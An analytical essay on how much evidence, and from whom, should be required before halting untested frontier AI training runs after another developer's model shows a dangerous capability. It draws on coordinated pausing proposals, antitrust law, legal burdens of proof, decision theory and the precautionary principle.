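# Evidential standards for halting AI training runs that have not been tested

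## The question: what one dangerous model shows about runs nobody has tested

AI developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or helping someone build a biological weapon. When a test finds one, the result applies only to the model tested. Other companies may be training models of similar size at the same time, and nobody yet knows what those models will be able to do. Whether anyone should stop that training depends on an evidential standard, which is a rule about how much evidence a decision-maker needs before acting and who has to supply it.

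In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rulebook for dangerous capabilities, a model can reach this level in either of two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, and build working exploits for them, without human intervention. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

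All the evidence came from running OpenAI's own model, Astra. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second benchmark from 20 more recent vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra found and used two zero-days while working on that benchmark. In expert-led assessments, it built a chain of exploits that started with a browser opening an HTML file and ended with commands running on the host machine. This is strong evidence about Astra, even if OpenAI both gathered and judged it.

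OpenAI held back some of its own training for a time, then released Astra on 3 September with extra protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI's announcement of the Critical classification covers only its own runs, and other developers kept to their own schedules for frontier work. Anthropic had planned to start training its next advanced model in November but later moved the start to January. The reasons reported in InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) did not include Astra; they were to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its makers intend.

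### Runs, compute, checkpoints and triggers

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or trains an existing one further. A model consists largely of numbers called weights, which the run adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well or scores well on set tasks. During the run, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which evaluators can test before training finishes.

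Compute is the size of the run, and the usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. For the main training stage of a language model in which every weight takes part in processing every token (a token is a word or a fragment of one), a standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 10^12 weights and 2 × 10^13 tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Both N and D are in the developer's plan before the run begins, so an outsider with access to the plan can work out the size of a run that does not exist yet. Nobody can work out its capabilities that way with any confidence. That gap is why proposals to regulate untested runs so often fall back on compute.

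Learning what a model can do requires a capability evaluation, a test of whether the model can do a specified dangerous thing. A trigger is a capability level, fixed in advance, that starts a halt when any model crosses it. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes an earlier version of this idea, the "if-then commitment". If a model has capability X, its developer must have protections Y in place, and will delay development if they are not ready. Those protections are for the same model that meets the condition. A trigger for untested runs also applies to other models, so one company's test result stops another company's work.

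### The coordinated pausing scheme

The most developed proposal for a halt of that kind is *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It sets out five steps. In the paper, a model "fails" an evaluation when it turns out to have the dangerous capability.

1. Evaluators test frontier models, roughly those close to or beyond the most capable existing ones, for dangerous capabilities. The developer may run the tests, or a third party, or both.
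2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, fine-tuning included. The developer also stops building and deploying similar models, restricts access to similar ones already on the market, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers receive notice of the failure. They pause the development and deployment of their own similar models and hold back related research too.
4. During the pause the first developer contains the model, investigates why it failed, and tries to make it safer. The others take corresponding measures where these make sense.
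5. Work resumes once it meets a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett suggest setting higher than the danger threshold that started the pause.

The argument for halting untested runs depends on step 3. Alaga and Schuett support that step with a single sentence, which says one might expect that "similar capabilities will emerge in similar models". This is plausible, but they offer no data for it, and they acknowledge that the benefits of the whole scheme rest on plausibility because nobody has tried it. They also cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that AI labs should pause development if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected. The survey is good support for step 2 but much weaker support for step 3, because the statement those experts rated did not mention other companies' models.

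Alaga and Schuett do not define what makes two models similar. They list possible criteria, including architecture, size, training data and compute, but say that measures and thresholds for similarity are beyond their scope. Their conclusion names the question among those they skipped. That is reasonable for a first paper, but the scheme cannot run without an answer. Each criterion picks out a different set of runs, and some are easier for outsiders to check than others. Compute leaves traces in chip purchases and electricity bills. Architecture and training data are usually trade secrets, so a halt based on them would depend on what the halted company chose to disclose.

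The paper also has no procedure for a developer who has received notice to show that its own model lacks the capability and then continue. This second gap matters as much for evidence as the first. Read literally, step 3 would stop even a similar model that had passed every test the week before.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who holds the power to start and end a pause.

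| Version | Who tests | How other developers find out | Who enforces the pause | Who lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, a third party or both | Published results | Nobody, beyond public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The developer tells them | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers jointly |
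| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor tells them | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An outside auditor | A regulator tells them | The regulator | The regulator |

They like voluntary pausing least and think the law should eventually require pauses. Until then, they think the mutual auditor is close to the best trade-off between what society would want and what companies might accept. They also recognize that a leading developer might dishonestly declare a danger to make its rivals pause, and that one that has fallen behind might welcome any pause that lets it catch up. A loose standard of evidence would make both kinds of abuse easier.

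### The antitrust problem

Alaga and Schuett warned that a pause among competitors might break antitrust law, though they said they were not experts in it. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, examines the question for each version of a pause.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to restrict output, "per se", without hearing the justification. A joint pause takes the form of an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

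According to Felstead, purely voluntary pausing carries little legal risk because there is no agreement. It also achieves little, since a company that stops alone loses its lead to rivals. A formal pausing agreement risks per se condemnation. The mutual auditor is easier to defend because each company contracts with the auditor and not with its rivals, but one firm's failed test still suppresses another firm's output. The problem is hard because the features that would make a pause work, namely commitment, notification, verification and penalties, also prove to a court that an agreement exists.

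Safety may not help as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body argued that competitive bidding on price would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that a court might treat catastrophic AI risk more leniently, but a company's lawyers have to consider the prospect of years of litigation and triple damages before any court says so. The law firm Holland & Knight takes much the same view in *AI Pacing Agreements*, arguing that a safety justification is unlikely to save a pause that a court classes as a bare restriction of output.

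The worry has become less abstract since June. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of several rivals publicly agreed the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four paying subscribers sued those companies six days later. The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down, not to a company slowing down on its own. Their complaint is only an allegation, but that distinction is exactly the one between steps 2 and 3 of the pausing scheme.

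AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for an exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Officials have responded coolly. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Other current and former officials think existing law already leaves room for genuine safety work. They point, for example, to a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats. By analogy, telling a rival that a model has crossed a trigger looks fairly safe, but agreeing with the rival on what it will then stop doing does not, and the 2014 statement does not settle whether such an agreement is allowed.

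### Whether any law or agreement does this already

A statute would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies obeying it would not be conspiring. Felstead wrote in June that "nothing suggests one is imminent". Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, described American AI legislation at the end of November as largely stalled, though the new Congress in January might advance it.

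Current proposals would not allow an untested run to be halted because another model proved dangerous. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) offers what Amodei calls an early outline of possible legislation. According to InfoCom, the outline includes a power to block the training or use of a model whose capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. The limits apply to the model's own capabilities, so a rival model passing them would not count against it.

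Existing voluntary commitments also concern each company's own models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, a group of companies promised not to develop or deploy any of their own models whose risks they could not keep below set thresholds, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It makes each company responsible for "developing its own technology safely", as quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories agreed to meet regularly on safety standards, but the Center for AI Safety considers it an open question whether those meetings amount to an antitrust waiver.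 Anthropic's recent pause in the general release of new advanced models, reported in Eadicicco's (2026) *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, was also a decision about its own products.

None of these sources reports a law or agreement in force that halts one developer's run because another developer's model has crossed a trigger. One may still exist, and ruling that out would take a clause-by-clause reading of the EU's AI Act and the American state laws. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports a statement consistent with this finding. More than 1,200 of the companies' own staff signed it in July 2026, and it said that tools for coordinating across the frontier did not yet exist.

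### Burdens, standards and presumptions

Anyone who wants to design such a halt has to decide who proves what, and lawyers have a precise vocabulary for that.

"Burden of proof" covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for the issue to be decided. In many courts, for example, a defendant who claims self-defence must first point to some evidence of it. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and the side that bears it loses if the evidence falls short. A prosecutor who leaves the jury with a reasonable doubt loses, even if the defence has called no witnesses.

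The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. An ordinary civil claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability. On 1 September it wrote that it believed Astra had reached the threshold. If other developers' runs had depended on the finding, a standard met when OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability would have stopped them 25 days earlier than one met only when OpenAI believed Astra had it.

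A presumption requires a decision-maker to treat one fact as established once someone has proved another. Contrary evidence can overturn a rebuttable presumption. For example, many legal systems presume that a person missing for seven years is dead, but drop the presumption if the person turns up alive. An irrebuttable presumption holds regardless of the evidence against it. English law conclusively presumes that a child under ten cannot commit a crime, even if someone proves that a particular child is mature.

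### Three rules and four runs

With these terms it is possible to state three rules for what happens after a crossing.

- The presumption rule treats every comparable run as dangerous, and halts it, until its developer shows otherwise.
- The testing rule halts every comparable run until its model passes a capability evaluation.
- The proven-crossing rule lets every run continue unless somebody shows that its own model has crossed the trigger.

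"Comparable" here means similar enough to the model that crossed the threshold, usually in training compute. Neither Alaga and Schuett nor Felstead compares these three rules. A comparison therefore has to be argued from debates about precaution, drugs and AI that developed separately, without a published ranking to support it.

The presumption rule and the testing rule are easy to confuse because both stop the run when there is no evidence on either side. Under the presumption rule, the run can restart once any kind of evidence meets the standard of proof. For example, a developer might produce results from smaller models built the same way, or records showing that the training data contained nothing relevant to the dangerous task. The testing rule allows a restart only after a passed test.

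A presumption can be stricter than a testing rule, because it lets the decision-maker judge that a passed test was too easy and keep the halt in place. Under a testing rule, a pass is enough to lift the halt. A strict testing rule would never let a planned run begin, however, because a planned run has no checkpoint to test. A workable version has to let the run proceed at least as far as its first checkpoint.

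In a hypothetical case, Developer A's model crosses the trigger while three other companies are each training a model that nobody has tested. Run B uses the same compute as A's run and a similar training method. Run C uses the same compute but a different method. Run D uses a tenth of the compute.

Suppose the authority uses compute to decide which runs are comparable. The presumption rule and the testing rule then both stop B and C but not D. C's developer can obviously argue that a different method may well produce different capabilities. The authority has to weigh this as evidence under the presumption rule, but under the testing rule it is irrelevant, and C waits for its test like B. If the authority had compared runs by training method instead, C would never have stopped, but somebody would have had to find out how B and C were training their models, and neither company is likely to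 volunteer that information.

Under the proven-crossing rule, B, C and D all continue. A's result makes it more likely that B's model also has the capability, so the authority has a reason to look at B first. But it still needs evidence about B's own model, which it may be unable to get if B's developer refuses to share a checkpoint. D is the hard case for the other two rules, because if its developer has found a way to get the same capability from a tenth of the compute, neither the presumption nor the testing requirement will ever apply to D.

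## How strong the evidence must be, given the costs of the two errors

An authority deciding whether to halt an untested run might stop one that would have been harmless (a wrongful halt) or let a dangerous one continue (a missed danger). The worse a missed danger is compared with a wrongful halt, the less evidence the authority should need to halt the run.

Let p be the probability that the run is dangerous, given everything the authority knows. Let H be the cost of a wrongful halt and M the cost of a missed danger. Halting is a mistake only if the run is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p)H. Continuing is a mistake only if the run is dangerous, so its expected cost is pM. Halting is better when pM is larger than (1 − p)H, which rearranges to

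p > H / (H + M)

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the harm of a missed danger (M) and the harm of a wrongful halt (H), so nobody has to express either in dollars. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not". If a missed danger is 50 times as bad as a wrongful halt, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

"Dangerous" here means that the run's model would cross the trigger. Such a model might not cause a disaster. OpenAI, for example, released Astra with protections after classing it as Critical. M is therefore an average over everything that might follow from not halting a dangerous run. If one such run in a hundred led to a disaster 5,000 times as bad as a wrongful halt, and the others did no harm, M would be 50 times H.

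### The legal origins of the formula

John Kaplan, a law professor, derived this threshold for criminal trials in a 1968 article, "Decision Theory and the Fact-Finding Process". *The Uncertainty of Proof* explains his reasoning that a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt, multiplied by the harm of acquitting a guilty person, exceeds the probability of innocence, multiplied by the harm of convicting an innocent one. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the jury needs to be about 91% sure of guilt.

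Kaplan's formula counts only errors, and later critics pointed out that correct decisions have good and bad effects too. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, gives an example in which convicting a guilty person has a benefit as large as the harm of acquitting one. Counting that benefit lowers the required certainty from 91% to 83%. For training runs, the simplest repair is to keep the formula and define H and M as differences. H is how much worse it is to halt a safe run than to let it continue. M is how much worse it is to let a dangerous run continue than to halt it, after subtracting whatever good its model would have done.

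Kaplan's formula leaves out how the standard of proof changes what people do before they reach court, which Kaplow (2012) examines in *Burden of Proof*. A fine cannot undo past pollution, so its main use is to deter future polluters. A looser standard of proof deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages more harmless ones because people fear being punished by mistake, an effect Kaplow calls chilling. He argues that, for past acts, the best standard depends on how many people considering harmful acts, and how many considering harmless ones, would change their behaviour, which has very little to do with how likely the particular defendant is to be guilty.

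Decisions about future conduct, such as licensing a driver or approving a drug, are different because the authority permits or forbids the act itself. For these decisions, Kaplow's analysis gives a result close to the formula above, and the probability needed to prohibit an act can be very low when the act could do great harm. An examiner should demand more assurance from someone who wants to drive a lorry full of hazardous chemicals than from someone who wants to drive a car.

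A halt is a decision about future conduct, but developers will anticipate it, so it is what Kaplow calls a mixed case. A company that expects a halt at 2% may never start a run that would have been harmless, or may keep a run just below the size that counts as comparable. It may also decide against a run that would have been dangerous. Kaplow would add these effects to the direct costs and benefits of the halt, which could raise or lower the best threshold. The effects are hard to estimate for AI developers, and the calculations below leave them out.

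### Pausing to test

As a third option, the authority can pause the run, test the latest checkpoint, and then decide. Doctors can likewise test before deciding on treatment when they are unsure whether a patient is ill, and *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) works out when they should. It sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should not treat if the probability is below the lower threshold, should treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and should test and act on the result if it is in between.

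For a training run, let D be the cost of the delay (not to be confused with run D in the earlier example). Let a be the false-alarm rate, the chance that a safe model fails the test, and b the miss rate, the chance that a dangerous model passes. If the authority halts runs whose models fail and releases the rest, the expected cost of pausing to test is

D + pbM + (1 − p)aH

The first term is the loss from delay, which everyone bears. The second is the loss from dangerous models that pass, and the third is the loss from safe models that fail.

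If H = 1, M = 50, D = 0.1, a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the expected loss is 50p for continuing, 0.2 + 9.9p for pausing to test, and 1 − p for halting outright. Continuing has the lowest expected loss when p is below about 0.5%, testing does from there up to about 7.3%, and halting outright does above that. The values of H, M, D, a and b are only illustrations, and real AI evaluations may have quite different error rates.

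Suppose the three untested runs from the earlier example have these values of p: 30% for B (same compute as A's run, similar method), 5% for C (same compute, different method) and 0.1% for D (a tenth of the compute).

| Run | p | Cost of continuing | Cost of pausing to test | Cost of halting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 30% | 15.00 | 3.17 | 0.70 | Halt |
| C | 5% | 2.50 | 0.70 | 0.95 | Pause and test |
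| D | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.21 | 1.00 | Continue |

A test is useful only if its result could change the decision. If the model from run B, the most suspicious run, passed, the probability that it was dangerous would fall from 30% to about 8.7%. That is still well above the 2% at which halting beats continuing, so the authority would keep the run halted anyway. If run D's model failed, its probability would rise only to about 0.8%, still below the threshold, because nearly all failures on a test like this are false alarms when the models are so unlikely to be dangerous. Testing either run would be pointless even if it took no time. Testing run C could change the decision, because a pass would lower the probability to about 1.2% and a failure would raise it to about 30%.

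If B passed, the testing rule would release it despite the remaining 8.7% chance of danger, while the presumption rule would let the authority keep it halted.

A more accurate test would change the advice about B. If both error rates were a tenth as large, testing would be the best choice for any p between about 0.2% and 45%, and B is well within that range. With better evaluations, fewer runs should therefore be halted without testing.

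### From probabilities to evidence

A threshold for p does not by itself determine how much evidence a developer must bring. The likelihood ratio, which Kaplow (2024) argues can clarify many legal standards, measures how strong the evidence is. It is the probability of the evidence if the run is dangerous, divided by its probability if the run is safe. Multiplying the odds of danger by this ratio gives the new odds. Evidence that is equally likely in both cases has a ratio of 1, so it should not change the odds, however impressive it looks.

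Run D starts with a 0.1% probability of being dangerous. To justify pausing it for testing, the authority would need evidence about five times as probable if the run is dangerous as if it is safe. To justify halting it outright, the evidence would have to be about 79 times as probable. A report that run D's developer had hired the team behind A's model might meet the lower requirement, but is very unlikely to meet the higher one.

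B's developer instead needs evidence that its run is safe. That evidence must be more than five times as probable if the run is safe as if it is dangerous before a test becomes worthwhile, and about 85 times as probable before the run should resume without one. Suppose the developer shows that smaller models built the same way lack the capability, and that this result is three times as probable if the full-sized model is safe. The probability of danger falls from 30% to 12.5%, but B should stay halted because the evidence is still too weak to make a test worthwhile.

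### What can be undone

A company can usually resume a halted run from its last checkpoint, but nobody can call back stolen weights once the thief has copied them, or a virus that is already spreading. Economists have studied this kind of asymmetry since the 1970s. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considered it for the development of natural land, and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) treated a closely related problem.

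If an all-or-nothing step is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, expecting to learn more is a reason to wait that a plain comparison of expected costs misses. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) points out that this can justify waiting even when waiting is costly. The OECD uses the term quasi-option value for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In Run C, for example, the best choice without a test is to halt, at a cost of 0.95. Acting on a test result reduces the cost to about 0.60 before counting the delay. The chance to learn is therefore worth about 0.35, compared with a delay cost of 0.1.

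A pause has no such benefit if nobody learns anything during it. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) explains that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time whether or not the development went ahead. That is only partly true of training runs. While B is paused, Developer A can study why its own model became dangerous, and evaluators can test B's existing checkpoints. But B's final capabilities may depend on training that has not happened yet, and a complete halt prevents anyone from observing them. For a run that has barely begun, it may be better to allow training up to the next checkpoint, under tight security, than to wait for evidence that cannot appear while the run is halted.

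Irreversibility can also count against a halt. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may be irreversible too, for instance when a company has bought equipment with only one use. This is less of a problem for AI chips than for fishing boats, a common example, because a company can use the chips for other work during a halt. The company can restart the computation later, but if competitors outside the halt keep training, it may never make up a six-month delay. The public may also lose if the new leader is less careful. All of these losses belong in H.

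H also increases with the length of the halt, so a longer halt should need stronger evidence. Jellema observes that regular review makes wrongful preventive detention less harmful, because someone can correct the mistake fairly soon. A halt that expires after a month unless the authority renews it would have a similar advantage. If this cut H to a tenth of its value, the simple threshold would fall from about 2% to 0.2%. That assumes the short halt still prevents all of M, which is unlikely unless the authority spends the month finding out whether to extend it.

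The economic argument is less settled for decisions of degree, such as slowing a run or limiting its size. Narain and colleagues review earlier work suggesting that the irreversibility effect often fails for such choices, but argue that it holds widely and that the genuine exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. The dispute does not affect the choice between stopping a run and letting it continue.

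### When nobody agrees on the numbers

The most obvious objection is that people disagree about M. The economics writer Noah Smith published and introduced an essay on slowing the automation of AI research by Tim Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Smith sees a real possibility that AI-designed viruses will wipe out most of humanity in the next ten to twenty years. Fist and Khan take the risks seriously but stress that slowing AI could also delay cures for diseases. Readers who share their uncertainty could defend very different ratios of M to H.

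Surveys will not settle how to weigh the two errors. Jellema describes one about physical restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The median former patient thought that restraining someone unnecessarily was as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it. The median doctor thought that one such failure was as bad as seven unnecessary restraints. Under Kaplan's formula, staff would need to be more than 99% certain that a restraint was necessary if they used the patients' answer, but only 12.5% certain if they used the doctors'. An AI developer and an official responsible for biosecurity might disagree just as much about halting training runs.

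Jellema proposes choosing values, calculating the threshold, and revising the values if the threshold seems unreasonable. He tries this on an imaginary law that would detain repeat violent offenders for up to two years. His first values give a threshold of about 10%, which he considers far too low for taking away someone's liberty. His revised values give about 52%. Anyone can keep revising until the formula produces the answer they wanted, though critics can at least see which values to dispute. The method is even weaker for training runs, because few people have firm views about what probability would justify a halt, which leaves little to check the result against.

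A second objection is that M may have no upper limit. If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, the threshold falls to zero, and every run with p above zero, including D, would have to stop. It would not matter that A's model had crossed the trigger, because the other runs should have stopped before anyone tested it. But if a halt also had even a tiny chance of causing extinction, perhaps by giving the lead to a reckless developer, H would be infinite too and the formula would have no answer. Anyone who uses the formula therefore has to accept a finite M. Some versions of the precautionary principle avoid the problem by not using probabilities.

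People will also disagree about p, and this seems to me the harder problem for an authority that has to act quickly.

 

Alaga and Schuett gave no data on how often similar models have similar capabilities, so estimates will rest on judgement. B's developer has an interest in a low estimate, and a rival may prefer a high one. The authority still has to estimate p. Kaplow points out that starting probabilities matter a great deal in decisions about future conduct, and that it would be unimaginable for a doctor to interpret a test while ignoring how common the disease is.

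In *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe objected more generally to mathematical methods in court. He thought people had greatly exaggerated their usefulness and that the methods conflicted with other important values of a trial. Jellema replies that this worry is weaker for preventive measures, which have to rely on predictions anyway. The reply is even stronger for a halt, because halting a run doesn't require blaming anyone. False precision is still a danger, though, because the formula's result depends on the 30% for run B, which is stipulated rather than measured.

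### Decisions that hold across a range

The authority may not need exact values. The next table varies M and holds H, D, a, b and the three probabilities fixed.

| M, as a multiple of H | Test above | Halt above | Run B (30%) | Run C (5%) | Run D (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 42% | Test | Test | Continue |
| 50 | 0.5% | 7.3% | Halt | Test | Continue |
| 500 | 0.05% | 0.8% | Halt | Halt | Test |
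| 5,000 | 0.005% | 0.08% | Halt | Halt | Halt |

M varies by a factor of a thousand here, but runs B and C should not simply continue at any value in that range. Testing a run and halting it outright both begin by stopping it, so people who disagree about M can still agree to stop B and C today and argue later about what would let those runs restart. They cannot reach the same agreement about run D, because the right decision there depends almost entirely on M.

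It can help to ask how large M must be for a pause for testing to be better than continuing. M must be about 250 times H for run D, about five times H for run C, and only 0.7 times H for run B. Someone who thinks a missed danger is only as bad as a wrongful halt should therefore still want B's model tested. It is much easier to judge whether a missed danger is more than five times as bad as a wrongful halt than to judge how bad a missed danger is.

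The same approach works for p. With M back at 50, suppose experts' estimates of p for run C range from 1% to 20%. The low estimate supports a test and the high one supports a halt, so none of the experts has a case for letting the run continue untested. If some estimates were as low as 0.1%, the disagreement would affect whether to let it continue untested, and the authority would have to decide whose estimate to trust.

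Fist and Khan recommend "low-regret" preparations, meaning steps with little downside if the risks turn out to be overblown. They are writing about the automation of AI research, but the idea also applies to untested runs. If developers agreed on the tests in advance and kept checkpoints ready for evaluators, the delay would be shorter. Cutting the cost of the delay from 0.1 to 0.01 would lower the point at which testing becomes worthwhile from about 0.5% to 0.3%, so the authority could check runs that it would otherwise have to leave alone.

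## The precautionary principle and who has to prove what

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting on risks that science has not settled. People often turn to it when they cannot agree on how likely a disaster is. It has no universally accepted definition, and the name covers three claims of very different strength, only one of which would require a developer to prove that an untested training run is safe.

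### Three claims under one name

The weakest version of the precautionary principle is that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Governments endorsed it in Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which states that where a threat is serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage. A government can accept this and still do nothing if it thinks the threat is minor, the measure costs too much, or the evidence is poor as well as incomplete.

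Ashford, Barrett and other scientists, lawyers and activists made a stronger claim in the *Wingspread Statement* (1998). They called for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. They dropped both of Rio's limits, so the damage need not be serious and the measures need not be cost-effective.

The strongest claim, in the Statement's next sentence, is that the proponent of an activity, and not the public, "should bear the burden of proof". The participants did not add a standard of proof, and without one the burden may require nothing of the proponent. Run B in the earlier example has a 30% chance of being dangerous, so it is 70% likely to be safe. If B's developer only had to prove safety on the ordinary civil standard, more likely than not, it would meet that standard before offering any evidence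 of its own. If the standard instead treated a missed danger as 50 times as bad as a wrongful halt, the developer would have to show that the run was about 98% likely to be safe.

Principle 15 is compatible with all three rules for training runs, including the proven-crossing rule if the authority does not require certainty that a model has crossed the trigger. The claim that a threat calls for action counts against the proven-crossing rule, which lets B continue despite a 30% chance of danger. This claim fits the testing rule well, but it also fits tighter security around B's weights, and it does not settle who should run the test. Only the claim about the burden of proof leads to the presumption rule. It also supports the testing rule, which requires the developer to supply one particular kind of proof.

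Most experts think the precautionary principle does not by itself call for bans or a reversed burden of proof, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2015). Anyone who wants the presumption rule therefore has to argue for it separately.

### The argument for shifting the burden

The usual argument for requiring a developer to prove that its training run is safe is that the developer holds the information about the run, creates the risk, gains if the run succeeds, and may cause irreversible harm. Each of these four premises has some merit but supports a weaker conclusion.

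B's developer knows its training data and methods and keeps the checkpoints, while outsiders can at best estimate its compute. If the authority had to prove danger from outside, the developer could win by refusing to share anything. But the developer does not know what an untested model can do either, and it has some control over what it finds out. An evaluator who gives a model poor instructions, few attempts or no tools may miss a capability that a determined attacker would find, and a company that needs a reassuring result has little reason to try harder. The developer's superior information therefore supports a burden of production, which would require it to hand over checkpoints and records, but is a poor reason to let it choose and run the tests.

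The claim that the developer creates the risk appeals to a common intuition that someone who keeps explosives in a cellar should have to show the neighbours that the store is safe, rather than the neighbours having to prove that it will blow up. But the comparison assumes that B is dangerous, as explosives are known to be, and nobody yet knows whether it is. B's developer also did nothing new on the day A's model crossed the trigger. A defender of the claim could answer that exposing other people to a 30% chance of a dangerous model already needs a justification, whatever a test later finds. This answer is persuasive for B but much less so for D, where the chance is 0.1%.

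It also seems fair that the company that expects the profit should pay for the proof, but that company captures only part of what a successful model is worth. If proof is so expensive that the company abandons a harmless run, its customers lose too, as do patients who might have benefited from research the model would have sped up. Rivals, including A's developer, may gain from the halt without having to prove anything.

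Irreversibility is a good reason to stop a run while evidence is missing, but it does much less to settle who should supply that evidence. An authority could stop run B, test its checkpoint at public expense, and accept the duty to prove danger within a month. During that month, this would guard against irreversible harm just as well as requiring the developer to prove safety would.

Together, the four premises make a good case for stopping B and requiring its developer to open the run to testing. They do not show that the decision should go against the developer if the evidence is still ambiguous after testing. That conclusion depends on the previous section's comparison of how much harm each error would do. If a missed danger is far worse than a wrongful halt, ambiguous evidence should count against the run, regardless of who produced the evidence.

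### How European law divides the burden

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), a policy statement rather than a law, sets out when the Commission thinks the burden of proof should move. Legislators require approval before sale for drugs, pesticides and food additives, and treat them as hazardous until companies have done the scientific work to show otherwise. For products that need no approval, consumers or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger. The Commission would let an authority shift that burden to the producer in a particular case, but rejects doing so as a general principle. According to the EU's own summary, EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the burden falls on consumers "in most cases".

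Training runs are among the products that need no approval, unless a legislature creates an approval scheme for them. Under the Commission's approach, an authority would need a specific reason to reverse the burden of proof for comparable runs, and A's crossing could be one. The Commission also notes that the law may exceptionally allow a product to be used for tests even when its risk is too uncertain for approval. This exception would suit planned runs, which have no checkpoint to test yet.

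The Commission says any precautionary measure should be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with similar measures. The authority should also weigh the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review the measure as the science develops. A halt would have difficulty meeting two of these conditions.

Non-discrimination means treating comparable situations alike and different situations differently, unless there are objective grounds for doing otherwise. A rule based on compute stops both B and C, despite their different training methods. The authority might say that compute is the only feature it can check. That justification would be less convincing once C's developer offered to show how its method differed.

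Consistency is more awkward. The Commission wants measures taken without full data to be similar in nature and scope to those already taken in equivalent areas where the data exist. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical and then released it with protections. If a company may sell a model that has the dangerous capability, it is hard to justify a long halt for a model that only might have it. This is a reason to let B resume once its developer adopts equivalent safeguards, even without a test. But safeguards on a released product, such as refusing certain requests, would not stop a thief from copying the weights of a half-trained model.

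REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, shifts part of the burden of proof to companies. Under its "no data, no market" rule, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data, with more required at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. This is mostly a burden of production. After registration the company may sell the substance, and an authority that wants to restrict it has to show an unacceptable risk. The burden of persuasion moves to the company only for substances on a special list, which includes some that cause cancer. To keep using one of these, a company must show that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

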